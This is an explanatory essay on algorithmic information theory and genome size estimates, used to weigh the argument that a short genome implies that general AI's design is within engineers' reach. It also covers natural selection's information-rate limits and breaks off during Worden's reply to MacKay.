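# How much information the design of general intelligence requires, and whether engineers can supply it

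## What it means for a design to contain information

General artificial intelligence (general AI) means a machine that can learn and do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. To judge how hard such a machine would be to build, forecasters have sometimes asked how much information its design requires, meaning how long a description someone would have to supply before the machine could start learning for itself. The human brain gives them a reference case. A brain grows from a fertilised egg that contains a genome, the DNA a person inherits. The genome is about three billion letters long and fits into less than a gigabyte of computer storage.

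The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil built an argument on this fact. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes his estimate that the genome's 800 million bytes shrink to about 50 million once software removes the repetition. He thought that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate the brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, called this "awfully bad logic". They disagreed partly about biology and partly because the word "information" has two exact meanings and several loose ones.

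### Bits, and what Shannon measured

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. Eight bits make a byte, which can distinguish 2^8 = 256 possibilities. A megabyte is about a million bytes and a gigabyte about a billion.

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon extended the idea to options that are not equally likely. On his measure an outcome with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising outcome conveys more than an expected one. The average over everything a source might send is its entropy:

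H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a race among eight horses. If every horse were equally likely to win, reporting the winner would take three bits. Bédard instead gives the favourite a 1/2 chance of winning, the next three horses 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the four outsiders 1/64 each. The entropy is then two bits, and a sender can average exactly two bits per report by using shorter code words for likelier winners.

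Entropy is a property of a source of messages, not of any single message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a very complex object. They see the same problem with DNA. One could treat an animal as one entry on a list of all the life forms on Earth at a given moment. But the list would have about 2^100 entries, a figure they call ridiculously low. Picking out one entry would therefore take only about 100 bits, which is far too few to specify how to build an animal.

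### The shortest program

For the design of one particular object, a different measure is more useful. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the object on a stated reference machine, meaning the computer or interpreter that runs the program. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. If U is the reference machine and x is the object, written out as a string of bits, then

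K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

In words: of all the programs p that make U print x and stop, take the shortest and count its bits.

The digits 01 repeated 500,000 times take up a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, when stored digit by digit, but the 18-byte Python program `print("01"*500000)` prints all of them. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no such short program, because nearly all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Bédard gives a counting argument for this. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. The small-genome argument amounts to a claim that the newborn brain is one of the exceptions, and that instructions for generating it are much shorter than the very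 long list of its connections.

### Changing the machine

The count depends on the machine. A task that fills a page in one programming language may take a single line in another that has the right command built in. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Any program for V can run on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. The interpreter's length does not depend on x, so the constant can be the length of this interpreter or of the one for the opposite direction, whichever is longer.

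The constant hardly matters for a long object, but it can dominate the measured complexity of a short one. An ordinary Python interpreter takes up megabytes, far more than the 18-byte program above or even the 125,000-byte string. The theorem puts no general ceiling on c, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) stresses. *LT^2C^2* (2013) gives the extreme case, in which someone can define a machine for any one sequence so that the sequence has the lowest possible complexity on it. Malmesbury compares living things with software in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, and one reader replied with a similar trick, an operating system that contains the video game Tetris and starts it whenever it meets an empty file, which reduces the game's length to zero bytes.

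Kolmogorov did not expect tricks like this to matter between reasonable machines. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) discusses a 1965 remark in which he supposed that description lengths on such machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible next to a genome of several hundred megabytes. But the machine that reads DNA is a living cell, and it isn't obvious that a cell is reasonable in Kolmogorov's sense, since it may itself contain much of the design.

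### Why every count is an upper bound

An object's complexity is at most the length of any program that produces it. Malmesbury uses file sizes as upper bounds of this kind, giving 6.5 kilobytes for Tetris and 2.1 gigabytes for Microsoft Word. The true figures could be far lower. Several readers objected that Word's size mostly reflects how companies now write software, with much attention to cost and development time and very little to length. One recalled that Word used to ship on about ten floppy disks, or some 15 megabytes, although that version presumably did less. A compression program can lower the bound automatically, provided that the count includes the instructions for decompressing.

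However, no general method can find the shortest program that prints x. Running all programs in order of length and picking the first that prints x fails because some programs never stop, and, as Alan Turing showed, no general test can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow (the halting problem). You can run many programs side by side and keep lowering the bound, but you can't generally know when it has reached the true value.

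No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose a program M could. A larger program could then use M to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. If M and the instructions around it take up one million bits, and writing the number "two million" adds about 40, the larger program is roughly 1,000,040 bits long. But by definition, no program of two million bits or fewer can print that string, so M cannot exist. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) surveyed attempts to approximate K(x) and judged that the theoretically sound ones are not readily applicable.

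This is less of a handicap for arguments about the genome than it might seem, because an upper bound is enough to show that a design is short. However, two upper bounds cannot establish that one thing is simpler than another. Malmesbury writes that the information for a human body takes less storage than Word. That is true of the two files, but it doesn't follow that a human has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than Word.

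### Design, learning and search

DNA is a double chain of chemical units joined in pairs. Each base pair can take one of four forms, so it carries at most two bits. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein or some other working molecule. The brain consists largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Experience changes how strongly one neuron acts on the next.

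The nearest artificial counterpart is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters (or weights). Engineers write training code, which fixes the network's layout and the rule for adjusting its parameters. They then run this code on training data, such as text or images, to set the parameters.

People debating brains and genomes often confuse three quantities. One is design information, which is everything fixed before a system starts to learn, including its structure, learning rules, goals and built-in responses. For a person, the main candidate for where this information is stored is the genome. For an AI model, it is mostly in the training code.

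A system learns more information after it is designed, possibly far more than the design itself contains. One commenter on Malmesbury's essay compares the genome to a repository of training code, which is often tiny compared with the terabytes of parameters that training can produce. The extra information comes from the training data and the random numbers used during training. Anyone who had both, along with the code, could reproduce the parameters exactly, so the complexity of the trained model cannot exceed the combined length of all three, give or take a constant. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* applies the same reasoning to people, adding the relevant part of the genome to what a child takes in, and estimates that adult intelligence requires less than 300 megabytes. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that adults' talk already contains most of what a child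 would otherwise learn by looking and touching.

The work needed to find a design is measured in trials, computation or years of research rather than in length, and even a short design can take a great deal of work to find. The commenter who compared the genome to training code illustrates this with Minecraft, a game that generates its landscapes from a starting number called a seed. If a player wants a particular arrangement at a particular spot, and the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, the player should expect to try about 2^100 seeds, or 10^30, before one works. The seed that works would be only about thirty digits long.

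Kolmogorov complexity leaves out both this work and running time. The fridge essay mentions in a footnote that human-level intelligence might become much simpler to describe if the description could include evolution. A short program that simulated a planet for a few billion years and picked out the cleverest animal would count as a short description of that animal's brain, even if no computer could finish the run. Programmers need a description that they can find and that a real machine can execute.

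### The small-genome argument

Kurzweil's reasoning, and later versions of it, come down to something like this:

1. The genome bounds the inherited design. Specifying the structure and learning rules of a newborn's brain takes no more information than the genome holds.
2. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so the relevant design is shorter still.
3. Engineers already write programs longer than that.
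4. Therefore the design of a general intelligence is within engineers' reach.

The argument uses the genome only as a measure of size and does not require anyone to work out from the DNA how the brain works. According to *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, Kurzweil and Myers agree that this is impossible and that people who want to reverse-engineer the brain have to examine the brain.

Premise 1, that the genome bounds the inherited design, faces the objection about reference machines. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so some of the design may be in the egg or the womb. One of Malmesbury's readers imagines giving human DNA to an alien, who would need a lot of other information to produce a human. Critics also say that an adult brain contains far more information than the genome, because people learn. This second objection applies to the claim that the genome bounds the finished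 mind, which is stronger than premise 1. People on both sides have confused the two claims.

Biologists can challenge premise 2, that only part of the genome concerns the brain, by disputing how much of our DNA does anything. They can also doubt that the brain has a separate share that could be measured, because many of the genes that help build the brain also help build other organs.

The complaint about Word's size also applies to Premise 3, that engineers already write longer programs. If most of a large program is padding, its file size overstates the design information its programmers supplied. Comparing bytes of DNA with bytes of machine code also means comparing lengths on two different reference machines.

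Someone could grant all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because even a short design may be out of reach if nobody knows how to find it. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* accepts the case for a small design but leaves open how anyone could understand and reproduce the algorithm. Malmesbury goes further and treats shortness as the obstacle. Each human kidney has about a million filtering units, called nephrons, which all assemble themselves from a single cell whose genome has perhaps 150 megabytes of useful content. Engineers can build an artificial kidney that works, but they have never written so short a description of a machine that builds itself. Malmesbury concludes that people cannot make a butterfly because butterflies are too simple for us. If that is right, the small size of the genome is a reason to expect the engineers' task to be harder.

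## How much information the human genome holds, and how much of it concerns the brain

The small-genome argument depends on the size of the inherited design. Published estimates range from about 1.5 gigabytes down to 6 kilobytes, a factor of 250,000, mostly because they measure different things. Measurement error explains very little of the spread. This section therefore starts with the whole genome and subtracts one part at a time.

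### The raw count

A cell keeps its DNA in separate pieces called chromosomes. The science blogger Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, adds up their lengths: 2.875 billion base pairs for chromosomes 1 to 22, 156 million for the X chromosome and 62 million for the Y. One of each comes to about 3.1 billion base pairs, or letters. At two bits a letter:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 megabytes

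Most cells hold two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and doubling the figure gives 1.55 gigabytes. (The exact totals are slightly lower, 1.51 gigabytes for women and 1.49 for men, because nobody has two X chromosomes and two Y chromosomes.) The second copy adds hardly any information. Dynomight estimates that two random people's genomes are about 99.6% similar, after allowing for stretches that one person has and the other lacks. The two copies in one person are roughly that similar to each other, so the second can be described by listing its differences from the first.

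That list would be short. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (2020) builds on DNAZip, a program that stores one person's genome as differences from a standard human sequence. For each known single-letter variant in a public catalogue, DNAZip records a one or a zero to show whether the person has it. A whole genome took 4.2 megabytes, and a better code for the ones and zeros cut that to 3.9. A second parental copy should take a similar few megabytes, less than 1% of 775 megabytes.

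A human genome fits into 4 megabytes only if the reader already has the standard sequence and the catalogue, which the figure does not count. Dynomight identifies this kind of figure with Shannon's measure, and it has the same fault as the 100 bits that pick out one animal from a list. The 4 megabytes leave out the DNA that everyone shares, which holds most of the instructions for building a brain.

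### What compression removes

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that a program can restore it exactly. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) reports that even the best general-purpose compressors do 5 to 10% worse on DNA than specialised ones, and gives about 580 megabytes as the compressed size of a human genome. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) reports compressing a complete genome to about 539 megabytes, then the best result on a public benchmark. That is about 1.4 bits per letter, roughly 30% less than the 2 bits needed to store each letter without compression.

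The saving is so modest because of the way DNA repeats itself. JARVIS3 assigns probabilities to each letter on the basis of the letters before it. When a run of a dozen or so letters matches an earlier run, the program starts a repeat model, which predicts that whatever followed the earlier run will follow this one too. If the model has so far been right h times and wrong m times, its next prediction gets the probability

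P = (h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

and the other three letters share the remainder equally. Shannon's formula then gives the cost of each letter in bits. After 18 right predictions and 2 wrong ones, P is 19/22. A correct prediction costs only 0.2 bits at that point, but an incorrect one costs about 4.5. If the repeat goes on matching nine letters in ten, the average is roughly 0.64 bits per letter.

Repeats make up about 50 to 60% of human DNA, by Dynomight's figures. But they are rarely exact, because each copy has collected its own mutations since it arose, and a lossless compressor has to record all of them. If 55% of the genome took 0.64 bits per letter and the rest took the full two bits, the total would still be about 485 megabytes.

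Genes can be compressed even less. *Hecate* (2026) cites a 1999 paper by Nevill-Manning and Witten, "Protein is incompressible". They tried to predict each amino acid (one of the units that make up a protein) from the ones before it, and found that using more of the preceding amino acids soon stopped improving the predictions. Most of the savings from compressing the genome therefore come from DNA that doesn't code for protein.

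A better compressor could always lower the bound. *Comparison of Compression-Based Measures with Application to the Evolution of Primate Genomes* treats a compressor as a program for describing strings, which works well only if it can handle the peculiarities of DNA, such as stretches that recur in reverse. But a dramatic improvement looks unlikely, because letters change at random where mutations do no harm, and random changes have no short description. The gains are also getting small. Sousa and colleagues beat the previous record for the human genome by about 4 megabytes.

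### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil needed far more compression than this to get from 800 million bytes to 50 million. Fifty million bytes for the whole genome would mean 0.13 bits per letter, and the JARVIS3 file is more than ten times as large. He then assigned half of the 50 million bytes to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, that makes his million lines of code.

Kurzweil's estimates also varied. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that a genome of "only twelve million bytes" specifies the brain. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he applied a compression ratio of 30 to 1 and got about 23 million bytes, although 800 million divided by 30 is nearer 27 million. The twelve million may be the brain's share of the genome, calculated as half of the 23 million. Kurzweil (2006) put the genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, and Kurzweil (2007) at 50 to 100 million.

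His main evidence was that the genome contains repeated sequences. In 2007 he mentioned Alu, a sequence that he said has 300,000 copies. In *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006), the mathematician Warren D. Smith gives a count of over a million, or about 11% of our DNA. So even a compressor that removed Alu entirely would save only about 11%.

Kurzweil's derivation fails, because he can't have meant to discard useless DNA as well as compress the genome losslessly. He did mention using "knowledge of the structure of the genome", which could include knowing which DNA is useless. But in the same talk he said that his estimate covered the whole genome, including the so-called junk, which he didn't think was junk. His number is nevertheless close to what biologists get when they leave out the apparently useless DNA.

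### The part that natural selection preserves

Genome size is a poor guide to how much design an animal needs. In Smith's list of genome sizes, the lungfish has 200 billion bits, about thirty times as many as a human. A pufferfish has 780 million bits, roughly an eighth of the human figure, but about as many genes as a human. Unless lungfish are extraordinarily complex, most of their DNA can't contribute much to their design.

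Biologists can estimate the useful part of the genome by looking for constrained sequence, meaning DNA that has changed more slowly than chance predicts. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but when one damages something important, its carriers tend to leave fewer descendants and the mutation disappears. Over millions of years, useful DNA therefore diverges less between species than the rest.

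In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) used insertions and deletions to estimate how much of the genome natural selection has been protecting. Each insertion or deletion appears as a gap when the DNA of two species is lined up. If the gaps fall at random, the lengths of the unbroken stretches between them follow a predictable distribution. A surplus of long stretches shows how much of the DNA has been protected. They estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is protected, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. That is about 254 million letters, or 64 megabytes at two bits each.

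The Zoonomia project compared the genomes of 240 mammal species. For the project, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, looked at how often individual letters had changed, and took old repeats as their standard for DNA that selection ignores. They found that at least 10.7% of the human genome is constrained, or 332 million letters, which makes 83 megabytes. They could point with confidence to only 101 million of those letters, or 25 megabytes. For the rest, the statistics show that there are too many slow-changing positions without showing which ones they are. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also arrived at 25 megabytes, but by an unrelated argument about the speed of natural selection.)

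These methods miss some useful DNA. DNA that became useful recently, which may include some of what makes humans unusual, hasn't had time to accumulate noticeably fewer changes than the rest of the genome. DNA seems to gain and lose usefulness often. Rands and colleagues estimated that only 2.2% of the human genome has remained under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages separated. Selection may also preserve the length of a stretch of DNA but not its letters, for example where the DNA acts as a spacer.

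Two bits is too high an estimate of the information in each letter of DNA that selection preserves. A gene uses three letters, or six bits of storage, to specify each amino acid, but the choice among 20 amino acids and a stop signal carries at most 4.4 bits. Selection also preserves DNA for digestion and fighting infections, so only some of the preserved DNA concerns thinking.

The ideal measure would be what Dynomight calls phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest DNA that would still grow into a person with the same appearance and abilities. Nobody knows how to compute it. Dynomight guesses that one could remove between 75 and 98% of the DNA, which would leave 30 to 375 megabytes for both parental copies together. Dynomight gives the range as 60 to 750 megabytes, but that calculation counts the two bits per letter twice.

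An estimate of somewhat below 100 megabytes for the functional genome seems reasonable, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is close to that. The difference between 50 and 83 megabytes hardly matters to the argument that the inherited design is small.

### Why the brain has no clear share

Kurzweil then assigned half of the total to the brain, but genes aren't divided up by organ. The gene PAX6, for instance, helps to build the eyes, parts of the brain and the pancreas. Neurons also need the same basic machinery as other cells, such as that for making proteins and releasing energy. Whether to count the information for this machinery in the brain's share depends on what the estimate will be used for.

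One could count everything that it takes to specify a brain starting from nothing. Most of the functional genome would then qualify, because a brain consists of cells and a developing brain needs a body around it. Alternatively, one could ask how much shorter the genome could be if the animal needed no brain. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, this second quantity is roughly

K(body with brain) − K(body without brain)

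It could be far smaller, since the body would need most of the cellular equipment anyway. Neither quantity exactly matches what an AI engineer needs, which is the information that determines what neurons compute, without the instructions for nourishing them. The genome doesn't store the two separately.

Kurzweil's estimates for the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains more than half of the brain's neurons, show how much the amount of information depends on what is counted. He said in 2006 that a few thousand bytes describe its wiring, and in 2007 he put its design at tens of thousands of bytes. Either could be a fair estimate for the repeating pattern of connections, but both leave out the instructions for making the four types of neuron that the pattern connects, which would take many more genes.

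Gene-expression data can narrow the range a little. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA, usually to make a protein, and researchers can measure this RNA in different tissues. In *An anatomically comprehensive atlas of the adult human brain transcriptome*, Hawrylycz, Lein and colleagues (2012) found that 84% of genes are expressed in at least one part of the brain. But the Human Protein Atlas, a public database of where the body uses each gene, lists only roughly 2,600 of 20,000 genes, or about 13%, as distinctly more active in the brain than in other tissues.

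If the brain's share of the functional genome were the same as its share of the genes, it would be between 8 and 70 megabytes. The lower figure is 13% of 64 megabytes, and the upper is 84% of 83 megabytes. Kurzweil's estimate of 25 million bytes falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

Even this range is doubtful, because it relies on counts of expressed genes, while most constrained DNA lies outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Much of this noncoding DNA controls when and where genes are active. A gene that works in ten organs may have separate control sequences for several of them, and one could in principle assign some of these sequences to the brain, but not by counting genes. Data from adult tissue also miss genes that help to lay out the brain in the womb and then become inactive. And a gene can be active in a neuron without contributing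 to how the brain learns or reasons.

### What changed after the split from chimpanzees

One way to avoid dividing the genome between organs is to consider only the genetic changes on the human line since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, about six million years ago. If that ancestor lacked human intelligence, whatever evolution added to produce that intelligence must be among those changes.

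Smith relied on the counts that an international consortium published in 2005 with the chimpanzee genome: 35 million single-letter differences and 5 million insertions or deletions. Where the two genomes line up directly, they are almost 99% identical, and the figure falls to 96% after counting the insertions and deletions. Smith kept 2% of the differences, on the view that the other 98% of human DNA was junk, and allowed ten bits to describe each one:

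40 million × 0.02 × 10 bits = 8 million bits = 1 megabyte

Each change takes about ten bits to record. If 800,000 changes are scattered through 62 million letters, the position of each takes nearly eight bits and the new letter takes one or two. All the changes together therefore take about one megabyte. About half of them happened on the chimpanzee side, which leaves 500 kilobytes for the human side. Counting only the changes in exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the final RNA, would halve that again.

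Smith's 2% now looks too low. Replacing it with the constrained shares of 8.2% and 10.7%, and dropping the restriction to exons, gives about 2 to 2.7 megabytes by the same method. This is probably too high, since constrained DNA has by definition changed less than the rest.

The 2005 counts are also out of date. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, found that between 12.5 and 27.3% of an ape's genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another ape's. Most of the extra difference is in repetitive and duplicated DNA that earlier methods couldn't read. This DNA adds many letters but perhaps little information, because an instruction to copy a stretch of DNA is short however long the stretch is. A copy can still matter a great deal if it contains a working gene.

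Other researchers have looked for the changes most likely to be important, including those in human accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals and then changed unusually fast in humans. *An RNA gene expressed during cortical development evolved rapidly in humans* (Pollard, Salama and colleagues, 2006) describes the most extreme case, HAR1. In the human lineage, 18 of its 118 letters changed, where the normal rate would predict fewer than one. HAR1 is active in the developing cortex, the brain's outer layer.

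*Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers* (Capra, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) combined several searches into a list of 2,649 such regions outside protein-coding DNA. At around 250 letters each, they would fit into less than 200 kilobytes. The paper predicted that at least 30% of the regions switch genes on during development, but some do so in the limbs or the heart, so the list isn't specific to intelligence. It may also be incomplete, because the method can't find important changes in DNA that was already changing quickly in other animals.

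### Smith's 6 and 81 kilobytes

Smith's best-known figures are lower still, because he counted the information in the proteome, by which he meant the whole network of chemical reactions in a cell, rather than in DNA. He reasoned that information passes from DNA through RNA and proteins to the growing body, and that the narrowest point on this route, which he took to be the proteome, gives the tightest upper bound. He argued that someone who knew the network's equations and the starting concentrations in a fertilised egg could predict how the entire body and brain would develop.

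He then estimated how many bits it would take to write those equations down. He assumed that two other chemicals directly influence the concentration of each chemical, not counting common ones such as water. Specifying these pairs for D kinds of chemical takes D × log₂(D(D−1)/2) bits. For each chemical, he added 48 bits for the strengths of the interactions and five for its starting concentration.

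The two models count different things as chemicals. Cells cut out parts of the RNA copied from a gene (the introns) and join the remaining parts (the exons). In the bacterial model, Smith ignored these pieces and counted 23,000 proteins plus 10,000 other chemicals. In the exon-dominance model, he counted every intron and exon as another chemical that might regulate the cell.

| | Bacterial model | Exon-dominance model |
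|---|---|---|
| Kinds of chemical | 33,000 | 414,800 |
| Which chemicals interact | 0.66 million bits | 10.4 million bits |
| Strengths of interaction | 1.58 million bits | 19.9 million bits |
| Starting concentrations | 0.16 million bits | 2.1 million bits |
| Whole human | 2.4 million bits | 32.4 million bits |
| Divided by 50 | 6 kilobytes | 81 kilobytes |

The row on which chemicals interact contains a mistake. Smith's numbers match his formula only if the logarithms are natural instead of base-2. Correcting this raises the results to about 7 and 90 kilobytes, a small change compared with the factor of four he allowed in either direction.

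As a check, Smith adapted a calculation by the computer scientist Eric Baum. In a laboratory experiment, about one in 10^11 random protein chains could bind ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. If other protein functions are about as rare, specifying a protein by its function takes only 37 bits, compared with about 1,300 for its full sequence. Specifying about 23,000 proteins this way, and doubling the total to allow for regulation, gives 1.7 million bits for a whole human. This is close to the estimate from the bacterial model, but as Smith admitted, the calculation extrapolates from one chemical function to all of them.

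The division by 50 is the weakest step. Smith justified it by the 98% similarity between human and chimpanzee DNA, but a 2% difference in letters doesn't necessarily mean a 2% difference in the network. One changed letter can alter a protein that affects hundreds of others, while thousands of other changes may have no effect. According to his source, only 29% of genes code for exactly the same protein in both species. Nobody knows what fraction of the interactions differ.

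I also question whether the reaction network is a complete description, even before the division. Smith's equations track concentrations. Simulating a brain would also require a description of how cells move, stick together, change shape and send electrical signals. Some of that follows from general physics, but a protein's effects depend on its particular structure, which Smith reduced to a few coefficients. His 300-kilobyte description of a whole human is therefore short partly because the reference machine would have to supply a great deal of biology.

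Even if 81 kilobytes were correct, it would be the length of a list of changes to an ape. Chimpanzees already see, move, remember, learn from experience and live in complicated social groups, and an estimate of the human-chimpanzee difference leaves out the design for all of this. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, Smith was estimating K(human | chimpanzee), the length of the shortest program that produces a human given a chimpanzee as input. Engineers have no chimpanzee design to modify. If the common ancestor already had most of what makes general intelligence possible, the difference could be tiny even if the full design were tens of megabytes long.

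The genetic difference between humans and apes is better evidence for a narrower claim, that going from an ape's intelligence to a human's took little new genetic information. Even the larger estimates of the difference, 2 to 2.7 megabytes, support that claim. These estimates would be relevant to someone who had already built a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities and wanted to know how much more information human abilities would require.

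### The estimates compared

| What the estimate covers | Size | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parental copies | 1.55 GB | Every letter of both copies counts in full |
| One copy | 775 MB | Every letter carries two bits |
| One copy, compressed (Sousa and colleagues) | 539 MB | Every letter matters, including random mutations |
| Constrained DNA (Zoonomia) | 83 MB | Slow change in single letters marks useful DNA |
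| Constrained DNA (Rands and colleagues) | 64 MB | A shortage of insertions and deletions marks useful DNA |
| Whole genome (Kurzweil) | 23–100 MB | Repeats compress far better than anyone has achieved |
| Brain's share (Kurzweil) | 12–25 MB | About half of his genome figure belongs to the brain |
| Brain's share, from gene expression | 8–70 MB | Functional DNA divides up in the same proportions as genes |
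| Changes on the human line, in useful DNA | 0.25–2.7 MB | The ancestor's design is free; 2 to 10.7% of changes matter |
| Human intelligence (Smith) | 6 or 81 kB | The ancestor's design is free; 2% of the reaction network differs |

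## How fast natural selection can put information into a genome

The estimates so far start from the DNA that people have today. Evolutionary history provides another way to estimate the maximum size of the inherited design. If natural selection can add only so much information per generation, the most it can have added is that rate multiplied by the number of generations, however long the genome is. But published limits on the rate for a population like our ancestors' differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

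### What one round of survival can add

Mutation changes letters of DNA at random, and without selection it would slowly turn any useful sequence into a meaningless one. Selection counteracts this because animals with some variants leave more offspring, which makes those variants more common. The population's DNA then differs from what chance would have produced, and biologists can measure the difference in bits.

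A simple rule limits the gain. Suppose that a fraction P of the offspring survive to breed, and that a fraction q of the offspring carry some useful variant. Even if every carrier survives, carriers make up at most q/P of the survivors. Spreading the variant from a frequency of q to the whole population takes log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is Shannon's measure of how surprising it would have been to pick a carrier at random. One round of survival multiplies the frequency by at most 1/P, so it supplies at most

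log₂(1/P) bits

If two parents have 16 children and two survive, the surviving fraction P is 1/8 and the limit is three bits per generation. If half the children survive, the limit is one bit per generation, and a variant that one child in 16 carries needs at least four generations to spread to the whole population.

All the variants in the population share this allowance. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, compares a mutation that raises the number of offspring by 50% with one that raises it by 1%. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the better mutation uses up selection that could have favoured the other. Accidental deaths waste more of the allowance.

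Some selection is also needed to remove harmful copying errors. Mammals make roughly one copying error per 100 million letters per generation, or about 30 in each copy of the human genome. Until selection removes them, the harmful ones lower the population's average fitness (the expected number of offspring), a reduction that geneticists call the mutation load. A population is therefore limited in how much information it can keep, as well as in how fast it can gain it.

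### Kimura's and Worden's limits

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to quantify a limit on the speed of adaptive evolution, according to the science review Inference. When a new variant replaces an old one, carriers of the old variant must leave fewer descendants than carriers of the new one, and a species can produce only so many surplus young to make up for the shortfall.

Motoo Kimura converted this cost into bits. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, called the fitness lost during such replacements the substitutional load, Le, and gave the rate of gain as

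H = Le / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Le bits per generation

He put Le at 0.199, which makes the rate about 0.29 bits. At that rate, animals would have accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, repeated the estimate and interpreted it as the improvement in organisation of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors.

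Kimura derived the load from the hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and related quantities to keep the total load as small as possible. He checked some of the results against fruit flies. He defined the information in a change by how improbable the change would be without selection, not by how many bits it takes to store. He used Haldane's figure of one replacement every 300 generations, so 0.29 bits per generation comes to 87 bits per replacement, although a new letter takes at most two bits to write down.

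Robert Worden published a similar limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). His postscript of the same title (Worden 2022) restates it as log₂(B/2) bits per generation, where B is the average number of offspring per pair. This is the simple rule with P = 2/B. Worden applies it to "genetic information in the phenotype", where the phenotype is an animal's observable body and behaviour. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit.

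The limit holds only over the long run. For example, if a single gene had switched off eye development in moles but left the instructions for eyes intact, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

Worden expects real rates to be well below the limit. He imagines an innovation that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It is far too unlikely to appear all at once, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one animal in 16 has the right four bits for the first stage by chance, and with a 2% advantage, animals with those bits need around 130 generations to become half the population. The ten stages together take 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

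### Thirty-two kilobytes since the chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lines separated between five and eight million years ago, according to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*. Taking six million years, 23 years per generation and one bit per generation:

6,000,000 / 23 ≈ 260,000 generations
260,000 × 1 bit = 260,000 bits ≈ 32 kilobytes

Five million years would give 27 kilobytes, and eight million years would give 43 kilobytes. The total includes everything that selection added in our lineage, such as upright walking and resistance to new diseases, so the brain's share would be smaller.

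The result falls between Smith's 6 and 81 kilobytes but far below the 2 to 2.7 megabytes needed to list the changes in constrained DNA. Selection would have had to supply 60 to 80 bits per generation to account for that whole list. Either most of those changes spread by chance or the one-bit limit is wrong. Spread by chance is plausible because many mutations make little difference even in useful DNA.

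### MacKay's objection

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999, and again in a 2003 textbook, that the limit does not hold for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives.

If the genomes start out random, the number of good bits in a genome of G bits averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of a bell-shaped distribution raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so one generation adds roughly 0.4√G good bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 4,000 good bits.

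The gains continue because of recombination, the mixing of two parents' DNA in each child. It lets a child inherit good bits that arose in different ancestors, and it restores much of the variation that selection has just removed. Without recombination, selection can only multiply the best existing genomes, which then improve only through new mutations, and MacKay found that the gain drops to about one bit per generation. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* describes a similar effect in a model of bacteria that exchange DNA with their surroundings, although it also assumes a smooth relation between genes and fitness.

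Worden replied in 2022, six years after MacKay's death, that MacKay had never defined the information he was counting. He argued that a string of G bits takes G bits to store whether the bits are good or bad, and that only an observer who already knew which bits were good could count the good ones.

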